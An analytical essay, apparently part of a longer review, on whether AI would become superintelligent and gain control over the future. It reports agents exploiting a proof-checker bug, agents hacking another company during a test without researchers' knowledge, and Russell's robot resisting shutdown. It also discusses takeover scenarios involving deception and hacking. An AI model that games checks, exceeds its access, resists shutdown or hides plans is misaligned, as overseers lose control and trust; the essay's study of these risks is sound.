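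Many of the remaining weaknesses involve vision. Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from Scale Labs and the startup Elorian, has 522 questions about pictures and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room holds unspoken authority. According to iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian report, people scored 93.1 percent, GPT-6 Astra 53.6 percent and the median model 30.9 percent. In 94 percent of the errors the model missed something visible, and 5 percent were errors of reasoning. Longer reasoning didn't help overall and sometimes made the answers worse.

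Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for elementary questions that leading models get wrong. One example is counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a family of four closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. While designing the test, the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

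Small failure rates matter more in longer jobs. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, and a hundred in a row only 5 percent of the time. To finish a hundred-step job reliably, it would have to notice and correct its own mistakes.

Leading models also differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of stating that they can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this rate at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October it was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for the older Gemini 4 Argon. All four are among the most capable models in the world, so general ability evidently doesn't ensure that a model can tell which questions it can't answer.

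*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes AI's jagged abilities to missing mental processes, including metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. In one example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code repeatedly failed a task about chess endgames, whereas a student who got a bad mark would try a different approach. Claude Code had already loaded a chess library that could check whether its positions were valid, but it didn't use the library to do so.

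That account dates from March 2026, when AI scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. In September, when ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, the model wrote a set of tools for each game. One tool, written for a maze with guards, compared its predictions with what happened. This looks much like the missing ability, at least within a game, so a gap that exists today may be gone in six months. But the same model scored 53.6 percent on Humanity's Sixth Sense in October, so learning unfamiliar games faster than people had not brought its ordinary vision up to the human level. For AI to become superior in every domain at once, every gap of this kind must close.

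### Seven obstacles after AGI

Superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* calls ASI, must be broad, so a program that is superhuman only at Go or protein folding doesn't qualify. The paper also predicts that AGI will be jagged, or uneven in ability, when it arrives. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, the first system to match the median person at most cognitive tasks will be far better than people at some of them.

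*From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways from AGI to ASI that could all operate at once. Developers could keep scaling up computing, data and models, or they could discover fundamentally new methods, which is almost impossible to forecast. Large groups of AI agents could become superintelligent together, or AI could improve itself recursively. The paper compares recursive improvement to human evolution, in which genes, culture and the division of labour all contributed. Human genes change slowly, so culture and specialisation accounted for most of the change in recent human history. An AI can also rewrite its code and design, which are the equivalent of its genes. It can add to its culture by producing proofs, tools and data that later models learn from, and groups of AIs can specialise. Reed's laboratory would be strong on code but have little of the culture that comes from dealing with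 the world.

The paper also lists seven obstacles and a possible answer to each. It doesn't sort them by domain, but its descriptions suggest that some would slow AI down everywhere and others only in certain fields:

| Obstacle | Domains it would slow | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Mostly those without simulators or automatic checks | Simulations and data that AI generates itself |
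| Money, chips and energy run short | All | Income from AI, and more efficient AI |
| Large pretrained neural networks prove insufficient | All | New methods, found partly with the help of AI |
| Research gets harder | All, at different rates | More and better AI researchers |
| AI can't form new concepts | Mostly basic science and the arts | Large groups of AIs, or learning directly from the world |
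| Nobody can grade superhuman work | All, but mathematics and games least | AI-assisted grading and open-ended goals |
| Governments or companies slow AI down on purpose | All, or only some if the rules limit particular uses | Economic and military competition overrides the rules |

An obstacle that slows progress equally in every domain would delay superintelligence without making it more uneven. Obstacles that slow some domains more than others are a bigger problem for the second claim, because they could leave AI far ahead in some domains and behind in others.

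The paper calls the obstacle to discovering new concepts the abstraction barrier, an idea from co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as "force" and "cause". Lerchner hypothesizes that a model trained this way can recombine these concepts but can't discover new ones. The paper describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. It seems highly improbable that such a model could work out general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to find general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

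The comparison with the age before Newton is unfair because no person living then could have worked out general relativity either. Humanity first needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and experiments. Hassabis's test is better because a person did pass it. The paper suggests that AI's achievements so far, including AlphaGo's surprise move against Lee Sedol in 2016, mostly explore conceptual spaces that people had already defined. Most science consists of such work, so AI could surpass nearly all scientists without crossing the barrier, but it would still not surpass people at the rare and important work of founding a new theory.

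A related problem is the need for physical experiments, which the paper calls the embodied bottleneck. An AI may propose new laws of physics or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but it still has to wait for chemical reactions, and nobody can simulate an organism precisely enough to replace experiments. This affects biology, chemistry and the design of new chips, but hardly affects mathematics. It limits a field's progress more than it limits an AI's advantage over human scientists, who have to wait for the same experiments. An AI could therefore be vastly better than any biologist at choosing experiments while biology advanced only a few times faster than before. However, slow experiments also give the AI less practice, which strengthens Reed's objection in these fields.

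### A superintelligence made of specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that people often confuse the wide range of things an educated adult can do with humanity's ability to train a specialist for almost any task. No individual plays chess like Magnus Carlsen and also composes like Beethoven. To be superior in every domain, AI has to beat a different human specialist in each one, but the Singularity hypothesis does not require a single system to do all of this.

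Suppose again that a person scores (5, 5, 5) on three abilities and that machine X scores (9, 9, 2). Another machine, Z, scores (3, 2, 9). Neither machine is better than the person at everything, but a system that sends each task to the better machine scores (9, 9, 9) and beats the person on all three abilities. Neither machine has to improve at its weak abilities. Chalmers similarly suggested that a machine good at design could build another machine to perform surgery instead of learning to do it itself.

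*From AGI to ASI* describes such collectives as automated corporations or as markets in which AI agents trade services. Unlike a human organisation, an automated corporation can copy its best worker exactly, and the copies can share what they learn directly. An AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management.

The example with X and Z assumes that each task belongs to only one machine and that someone can tell which. Many tasks need several abilities at once. A surgeon has to see, reason and move, and three specialized machines sharing that work would have to coordinate within seconds.

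There is little evidence on how well AI systems work together. In the Remote Labor Index, the newer agents used a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this turned extra spending into better work. However, the leading model had a budget of up to $150 per job and the others had $50, so the comparison is not like for like.

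Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) gives evidence that AI still trails humans in some domains. Skillprint, which sells evaluations of how people and AI work together, had teams play a platform game in which a virtual rope connected the players. Human teams won 84 percent of their games, though they played only 25, and AI teams won 14 percent. The AI teams did worse as they grew from two players to three and four. Jumping in time with a partner has little in common with running a company or a research programme, so the result is better evidence about tasks that need moment-to-moment coordination, such as surgery.

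*From AGI to ASI* notes that today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, since their members are often copies of one model with different instructions. Human groups also gain from members who know different things, and nobody has established how far copies of one model can match this benefit. Copies may share blind spots, which would make a second opinion from a copy less useful than one from a different kind of expert.

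Mistakes and tricks can also spread through a group as fast as discoveries. The paper reports a study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. The researchers thought a group with such power could have contained the cheating. If this can happen in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, it will be harder to prevent in fields where people judge quality without a formal check.

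A collective also can't fill a gap that all of its members share. All 25 models tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense scored below people, so choosing the best model for each question would help only if the models made different mistakes. Otherwise, someone would have to build a better vision specialist, which is probably feasible because there is plenty of video to learn from. For negotiation or military command, a company would first have to find enough examples to train the specialist.

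## Would superior intelligence bring control over the future?

A group of specialist AIs could outperform people at every task without controlling the future, if people still chose the tasks. The outcome can be a utopia or a catastrophe, as the third claim of the Singularity hypothesis predicts, only if the AI or its owners gain enough control to decide what happens to everyone else.

### Bostrom's chain

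The best-known argument that it would comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Thorstad's account of the argument, superintelligence most likely emerges quickly, in anywhere from minutes to a few years, so one project gets far ahead of the others and gains a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's summary for the book's reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The project's AI has "cognitive superpowers", which allow it to form a singleton.

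*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would count, as would a superintelligence that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. A singleton could end arms races, which separate states struggle to do. But if it governed badly, there would be no better-run country to overtake it or take in its refugees, and surveillance might keep it in place forever.

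*Superintelligence 8*, the next post in the reading group's series, lists six superpowers: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Each counts as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI with all six would control the future almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether any AI could get them. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself until it has them, prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and then acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition.

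Some of these steps depend on speed and others on breadth:

| Step | Does it need speed? | Does it need breadth? |
|---|---|---|
| AI rises to superintelligence | Yes, for the rest of the argument to work | At first, only skill at AI research |
| One project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Yes, unless it can hold its rivals back | Only in fields that decide conflicts |
| The winner forms a singleton | No | Strategy, plus some means of force or persuasion |
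| The singleton stays in power | No | Enough to govern and to stop challengers |

No step requires superiority in every domain, though an AI that lacked one of the necessary abilities would be stuck.

### How big a lead?

In the historical cases that Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on the shape of growth. If capability doubles every 18 months, a project three months ahead is always 12 percent more capable than its pursuer. In Bostrom's own growth equation, where capability reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover, the same three months become worth more and more:

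| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Rival three months behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 17 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 17.9 | 259 | 7.9 | 33 |

These figures assume that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that growth is continuous. If instead each new model takes at least three months to develop, the leader is never more than about one generation ahead, and the lead is decisive only if one generation makes an enormous difference.

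In a guest section for the reading group, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that such a jump was likely. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends $100 billion would need a hundredfold increase, so his objection gets weaker as AI companies' budgets grow.

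Another participant replied that a project could dominate without outproducing the whole world. It might need only to overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He added that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to seize theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising jump would probably bring a decisive advantage.

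The participants also argued about Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Sceptics pointed out that epidemics and large numbers of local rebels helped the conquerors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that an AI would have human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them. The conquests show that a small group can win without being better at everything. But people can cut off an AI's electricity, and Cortés's opponents had no such control over his ships and supplies.

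### Is intelligence power?

Bostrom argues by analogy with humans, whose slightly better brains gave them power over all other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such power. Bostrom compares AI and people to people and mice. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but does not control the mouse.

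Some readers of Bostrom attributed human power to culture instead, meaning the ability to store knowledge and pass it on. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but none of today's machines. If these readers are right, superior reasoning alone would give an AI less power than Bostrom supposed. But AIs are unusually well equipped for culture, because copies of an AI can directly share what they learn.

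The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against equating superior intelligence with control over the future in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which people have gained mostly through tools. They therefore expect people and organizations to keep control of advanced AI, and more and more jobs to consist of directing it.

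Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that an intelligence explosion would not change this. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in laws, organizations and the physical world, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The two also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That claim looks less secure after METR's findings at Anthropic, but the argument about power doesn't depend on it.

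This argument depends on people keeping the limits in place. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that need permission. A hospital may take ten years to approve an AI, but that delay does not stop hackers from using one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. They are right almost by definition, but this matters only if the people contribute something. A participant in the reading group cited a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with an older program rated about 3050, lost by 3.5 to 0.5 to a newer program rated 3290. Based on the ratings alone, we would expect the older program to score about 0.8 in four games, so there is no sign that he helped.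 If the same happened in strategy or business, people with AI would be as capable as AI but would contribute only their authority.

The two sides disagree most concretely about forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think extra computation soon stops improving forecasts, unlike in chess, so good teams already get nearly all the accuracy the data allow. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution had no reason to make humans optimal forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never tied human ability to biology, since training and tools improve it. Their answer addresses Alexander's point about evolution but doesn't show that human teams are near the limit.

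In 2026 they co-wrote a paper on a different weakness, unreliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind. Unreliability would be especially damaging in a secret takeover, where a single mistake could reveal the plan.

### The weather, and other things that intelligence improves slowly

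Weather forecasting shows how slowly some abilities grow even when everything behind them improves. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double at a constant rate, then:

range of forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the starting data adds the same number of days. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that a tenfold improvement would lengthen useful forecasts for the middle latitudes from about 10 days to about 15. That implies a doubling time of about a day and a half. If every further improvement added another five days, the results would be:

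| Error in the starting data | Range of forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| 10 times smaller | 15 days |
| 1,000 times smaller | 25 days |
| A million times smaller | 40 days |

Data a million times better would let forecasts reach only four times as far ahead. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones, so later improvements should add less. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) defends the method behind the estimate against two critics.

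Machine learning does not remove the problem. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), noise in any starting data soon destroys the link between today's weather and later weather, so a model has nothing to learn from at long range.

The limit on weather prediction may be further off than meteorologists thought. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a machine-learning model, to search for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts of the weather in 2020. These cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. But the search relied on the later weather, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same starting conditions reduced errors by only 21 percent in a different model, which suggests that they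 partly corrected GraphCast's faults.

Errors doubled every 5.8 days in Vonich and Hakim's optimized forecasts. They warn against treating this rate as a property of the atmosphere, but if it were, a tenfold improvement in the data would add 19 days to the forecast range instead of five. The range would still grow only with the logarithm of the improvement.

A superintelligence that planned decades ahead would struggle to predict events wherever small causes have large effects, as they may in wars and elections. It would still have an advantage over its opponents, who would face the same chaos with worse forecasts. It could also control things that it can't predict, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast by reacting to changes in temperature.

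Slow experiments limit power more directly, since new weapons and medicines need testing. Slow institutions, however, can work in an AI's favour. Forethought calculates that if the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People who have to respond to an AI at that pace are likely to make worse decisions.

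### Rivals with similar AI

Even a very capable AI might not act as a single power. Katja Grace points out that its copies could together be worth more than all human labour and still serve thousands of different owners, as most technologies do. In a 2007 talk, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed making use of this kind of division of power, with many AIs and people living under a shared constitution. Machines could then monitor other machines that think too fast for people to watch.

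States could also restrain each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate. That would be difficult, because a rival needs only a few surviving missiles to deter an attack. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 did not lead to world domination. A member of the reading group thought it could have if the United States had bombed Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

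A leader might use its advantage before others caught up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the idea of using a decisive strategic advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force. The leader would need a lead large enough to win but short-lived enough to make waiting dangerous, and a rival that saw the attack coming could strike first.

A balance of power between AIs may not help ordinary people much. Two AIs that hold each other in check might still agree to ignore human wishes, just as rival empires once divided up territories without consulting the inhabitants. Rivalry prevents a singleton, but people could lose control in other ways.

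### Copies, persuasion and hacking

Running many copies of an AI could make up for some of the limits on a single one. *From AGI to ASI* projects that if effective computing power grew tenfold a year for another decade, someone who can run one copy of an AI today could run ten billion, more than one for every person alive. The copies could talk to voters individually or search millions of computers for weaknesses, and anyone who wanted to destroy the AI would have to find every backup. However, they could not make a drug trial finish sooner, and the paper also states that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

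Cheaper computing helps the leader's rivals too. The same paper conservatively estimates that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in two years, so a lead based on money alone would not last.

A superintelligence skilled at persuasion and hacking could overcome the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers four supposed checks on a superintelligence: it needs people to supply resources, the economy is not fully automated, people control the most destructive weapons, and people can switch it off. The paper argues that a superintelligence could acquire resources without human help, manipulate existing economic systems, gain access to weapons by hacking, and prepare for a shutdown. It might also become so embedded in power grids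 and financial networks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

These replies are plausible for a system that is far better than people at hacking, strategy and manipulation, but they assume such a system from the start. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a hacking test shows that this ability is no longer speculative. However, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether propaganda and persuasion could bring a decisive advantage without any physical attack or economic superiority. A system that excels at hacking might also lack strategic competence, which means anticipating what opponents will do and adapting when a plan fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this from solving technical problems.

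### Giving power away

People might also hand over control voluntarily. A company that lets AI make its purchasing decisions may outcompete one that pays people to check them, and government officials who rely on AI advice may lose the ability to judge it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that if a person has to approve every decision, the person tends to start approving without checking, or a less careful competitor wins. But they think other kinds of oversight can work, such as audits and limits on what a system can access.

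Even if AI always obeyed its owners, most people could lose influence. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that once AI can do all the work, states and companies will no longer have an incentive to care about ordinary people. Striking or withholding taxes gives people leverage only while someone needs their labor or money. Forethought lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, and obedient AIs would remove that obstacle.

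These routes depend on automation, not on an intelligence explosion or vast superiority. They are slower than Bostrom's scenario, so people have more chances to change course. But there is no obvious moment to do so, because each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own.

### Would a few decisive domains be enough?

Even if AI never became superior at everything, it might still become superior at the skills that decide conflicts. *Superintelligence 8* reports Bostrom's view that skills in only a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. But he was discussing a wise singleton, which by definition has no opponents, so his view only weakly supports the idea that an AI with a few superior skills could defeat opponents who fight back.

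In the reading group, one participant imagined an AI that traded shares so well that it gathered trillions of dollars and used them to buy other kinds of power. Another replied that people would close the stock markets and require paper signatures for shares before they let one trader own everything. Superiority in trading gives an AI power only while others agree to trade. Hacking, persuasion and weapons do not depend on consent, so superiority in them is more likely to be decisive.

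An AI that was superb only at AI research might also widen its lead by building itself better social skills. Reed's doubts about missing data apply here, because the AI would need some way to practise on real people.

An AI with uneven abilities would also have weaknesses that people could exploit. If it hacked superbly but depended on people to repair its power stations, they could bargain with it or cut off its electricity. To gain control, it would need every ability that the takeover required, or human allies to supply the missing ones. That is still much less than superiority in every domain, so the third claim could be true even if the second is false.

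### Risk arguments without an explosion

Thorstad approves of attempts to argue for existential risk from AI without the Singularity hypothesis, such as Joe Carlsmith's 2021 argument. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's superpowers with more ordinary sources of power: hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to destructive weapons. But Thorstad argues that anyone who drops the hypothesis takes on three burdens that Bostrom did not have.

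If powerful AI emerges slowly, it is harder to explain how it could form a singleton, because competitors have time to catch up and people have time to learn and react. This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by one system, but a weaker one against people gradually giving control away, which requires no singleton.

If the AI is less powerful, advocates of the argument have to show that it could cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad stresses how hard this is. Researchers increasingly agree that even someone who set out to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it is not enough to show that AI could crash markets, manipulate voters or misfire weapons. He thinks Carlsmith says too little about how such abilities would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070. However, the nuclear comparison is weaker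 evidence against disempowerment than against extinction, because a conqueror doesn't have to kill everyone. It is still difficult to show that the loss of control would be permanent.

The last burden is to show that the danger is urgent. If it is far off, safety research on today's systems may be useless for their successors, and later generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem. Since Thorstad published this in 2024, AI has come to do a large share of the work at the leading AI companies, and someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own progress can still expect very capable systems soon. Arguments like Carlsmith's can now meet this burden more easily, but the other two remain.

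## Why would the outcome be either utopia or catastrophe?

An AI that controlled the future could use its power well, badly or carelessly, and so could the people who owned it. So even if AI gained control, advocates of the third claim of the Singularity hypothesis would still have to show that the result could be wonderful, that it could be terrible, and that little else is likely. Writers have described the wonderful and terrible futures at length, but few have argued that outcomes in between are unlikely.

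### A world with its problems solved

In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Kurzweil predicted that people would reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution and end hunger and poverty. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules, to make almost any physical product and eventually turn even death "into a soluble problem". Yudkowsky once had similar hopes, and in 2001 he called reaching the Singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". He is now one of the best-known proponents of the view that the outcome would be catastrophic.

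Some optimists also expect people to upload their minds, copying them into computers and living on as software. Thorstad notes that this already gives believers a hard choice, because the brain scanning and freezing that might preserve a mind kill the patient. Anyone considering them must judge whether a singularity is near enough to be worth dying early for.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a more cautious version in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what AI could do if everything went right. He thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He rejected a sudden Singularity because running experiments, building hardware and changing institutions all take time. He was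 less confident that poor countries would share the gains, and saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace, so the good outcome he described also depends on political choices.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumed that humanity had already made those choices well. He described a "solved world", in which technology is as advanced as it can be and society is well governed, and asked what people would do there. They would lose their jobs, but the bigger problem is that even leisure and family life might seem pointless, because machines could choose a person's furniture or raise their children better than that person could. Bostrom answered that pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and self-imposed goals such as games could still make life very good. This responds to people who doubt that utopia would be worth having, but gives no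 reason to expect one.

Abundance alone would not create a utopia, because the outcome would also depend on who owned the wealth. Thorstad points out that, according to leading theories of growth, rapid progress in AI leads to runaway economic growth, and that without intervention a few technology companies would soon control most of the world economy. Workers competing with machines might not earn enough to live on. Some writers have therefore proposed windfall clauses, which would bind companies to redistribute profits above a certain level. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, doubts that technology companies would give up their privileges for everyone's benefit, given how they behave now.

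*Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, discusses a utopia that does not require AGI. In a 2024 book, S. M. Sohn predicted that automation would spread from office tasks to whole companies and finally to government, until food, energy and services cost almost nothing and poverty disappeared. The article calls this utopia unlikely but treats the same automation as a plausible route to "human subjugation by uncaring machines". The two sides disagree mainly about whom the technology would serve.

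### Could a superintelligence want anything at all?

The argument for catastrophe starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could understand ethics perfectly well and see no reason to act on it.

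Many people find this hard to believe because they expect a really intelligent being to notice that paperclips are not worth it. Chalmers traced the disagreement to two old views of reason. On David Hume's view, reason only tells us how to get what we want, so intelligence does not settle our goals. On Immanuel Kant's view, a perfectly rational being would also be moral, so a superintelligence might be good because it was so intelligent. Thorstad mentions a similar suggestion, that a rise in general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, but only "given suitable moral motivation". That condition matters because a confidence trickster can understand exactly why fraud is wrong and do it anyway.

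Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a better objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The intelligence that is supposed to grow explosively is general, and should include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The intelligence that can be combined with any goal is instrumental, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The argument is invalid if these are different kinds of intelligence, and one of its premises is false if they are the same.

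An advocate can reply by using "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. The abilities Bostrom thought would bring control, such as hacking, strategy and making money, are skills at achieving goals. A machine could have them without evaluating whether its goals were worth pursuing. This reply seems right, but it leaves the advocate with a modest thesis. Orthogonality concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train their models on human writing and human approval. The thesis only removes a reason for complacency, the hope that a superintelligence would become good without anyone's help.

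### Means that serve almost any end

Bostrom's other premise, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. He listed preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrated self-preservation with a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

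Grba objects that nothing would lead software with a fixed goal to define domination for itself and make that its ultimate purpose. But in Bostrom's thesis, the paperclip maker would seek control as a means of making more paperclips, not as its ultimate purpose.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to work out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to act. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more options open later. He found no such tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the results give at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

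Real AI systems may seek resources more often than Gallow's random agents, because developers train them on long, difficult tasks where extra access and computing power help. An incident in the summer of 2026 fits this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that this happened during a test without the researchers' knowledge, and that hundreds of agents coordinated to reach the open internet. Nobody had given the agents the goal of breaking into a company, but they did it for one task, which is far from seizing resources without limit.

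Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined both theses in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the actual goals to be strange and to depart from human wishes once the system is powerful enough to pursue them. They think such a system would seek the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and humans would die as a side effect or be killed because they might interfere.

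Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that everyone on Earth will most likely die. He suggested that an AI might design new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replied in the same article that making a working virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and fails if one piece is out of place. His objection is strong against an AI that is merely good at biology but weaker against a superintelligence, which would still need to run experiments but would by definition be much better at such work than he is.

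Other worried insiders are much less certain than Soares. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on giving AI the right values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, which is compatible with thinking that extinction probably won't happen.

### Why might there be nothing in between?

Russell gave one argument for expecting an extreme outcome. A machine maximizing something that depends on only some features of the world will often push the other features to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Suppose a machine has 100 units of land to divide, and it values each unit at 99 points if factories get it and 1 point if people do. Its score is highest when factories get all 100 units, so people get none, even though the machine places some value on their having land.

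But this assumes that the value of factories never levels off. If each doubling of the factories' land adds 99 points and each doubling of the people's land adds 1 point, the machine's best choice is to give people 1 of the 100 units. If it commanded a thousand times the resources of today's world, 1 percent of them would be ten times what all of humanity has now. People would be rich but control nothing, which fits neither extreme well.

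Christiano has argued that an AI with even a slight concern for humans might spare them, because doing so would use so little of its resources. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that needing few resources doesn't give an AI a reason to spare them. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because that is an equally small share of his fortune. Both points are right, but neither settles whether a superintelligence would leave people alone. That depends on whether training gives it some concern for them, and nobody knows how to check that.

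Another argument for expecting one of two extremes is that early choices could become permanent. Human regimes end because rulers die, successors want something else, or subordinates rebel. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would remove these causes. Software can copy its goals exactly and correct errors, so an institution run by AI could pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If so, small differences at the start would have enormous effects. But lock-in makes an outcome permanent without making it extreme. If people had locked in the institutions of 1700, the world would still have slavery, but it would also have music, marriage and trade, so it would be neither a utopia nor a wasteland.

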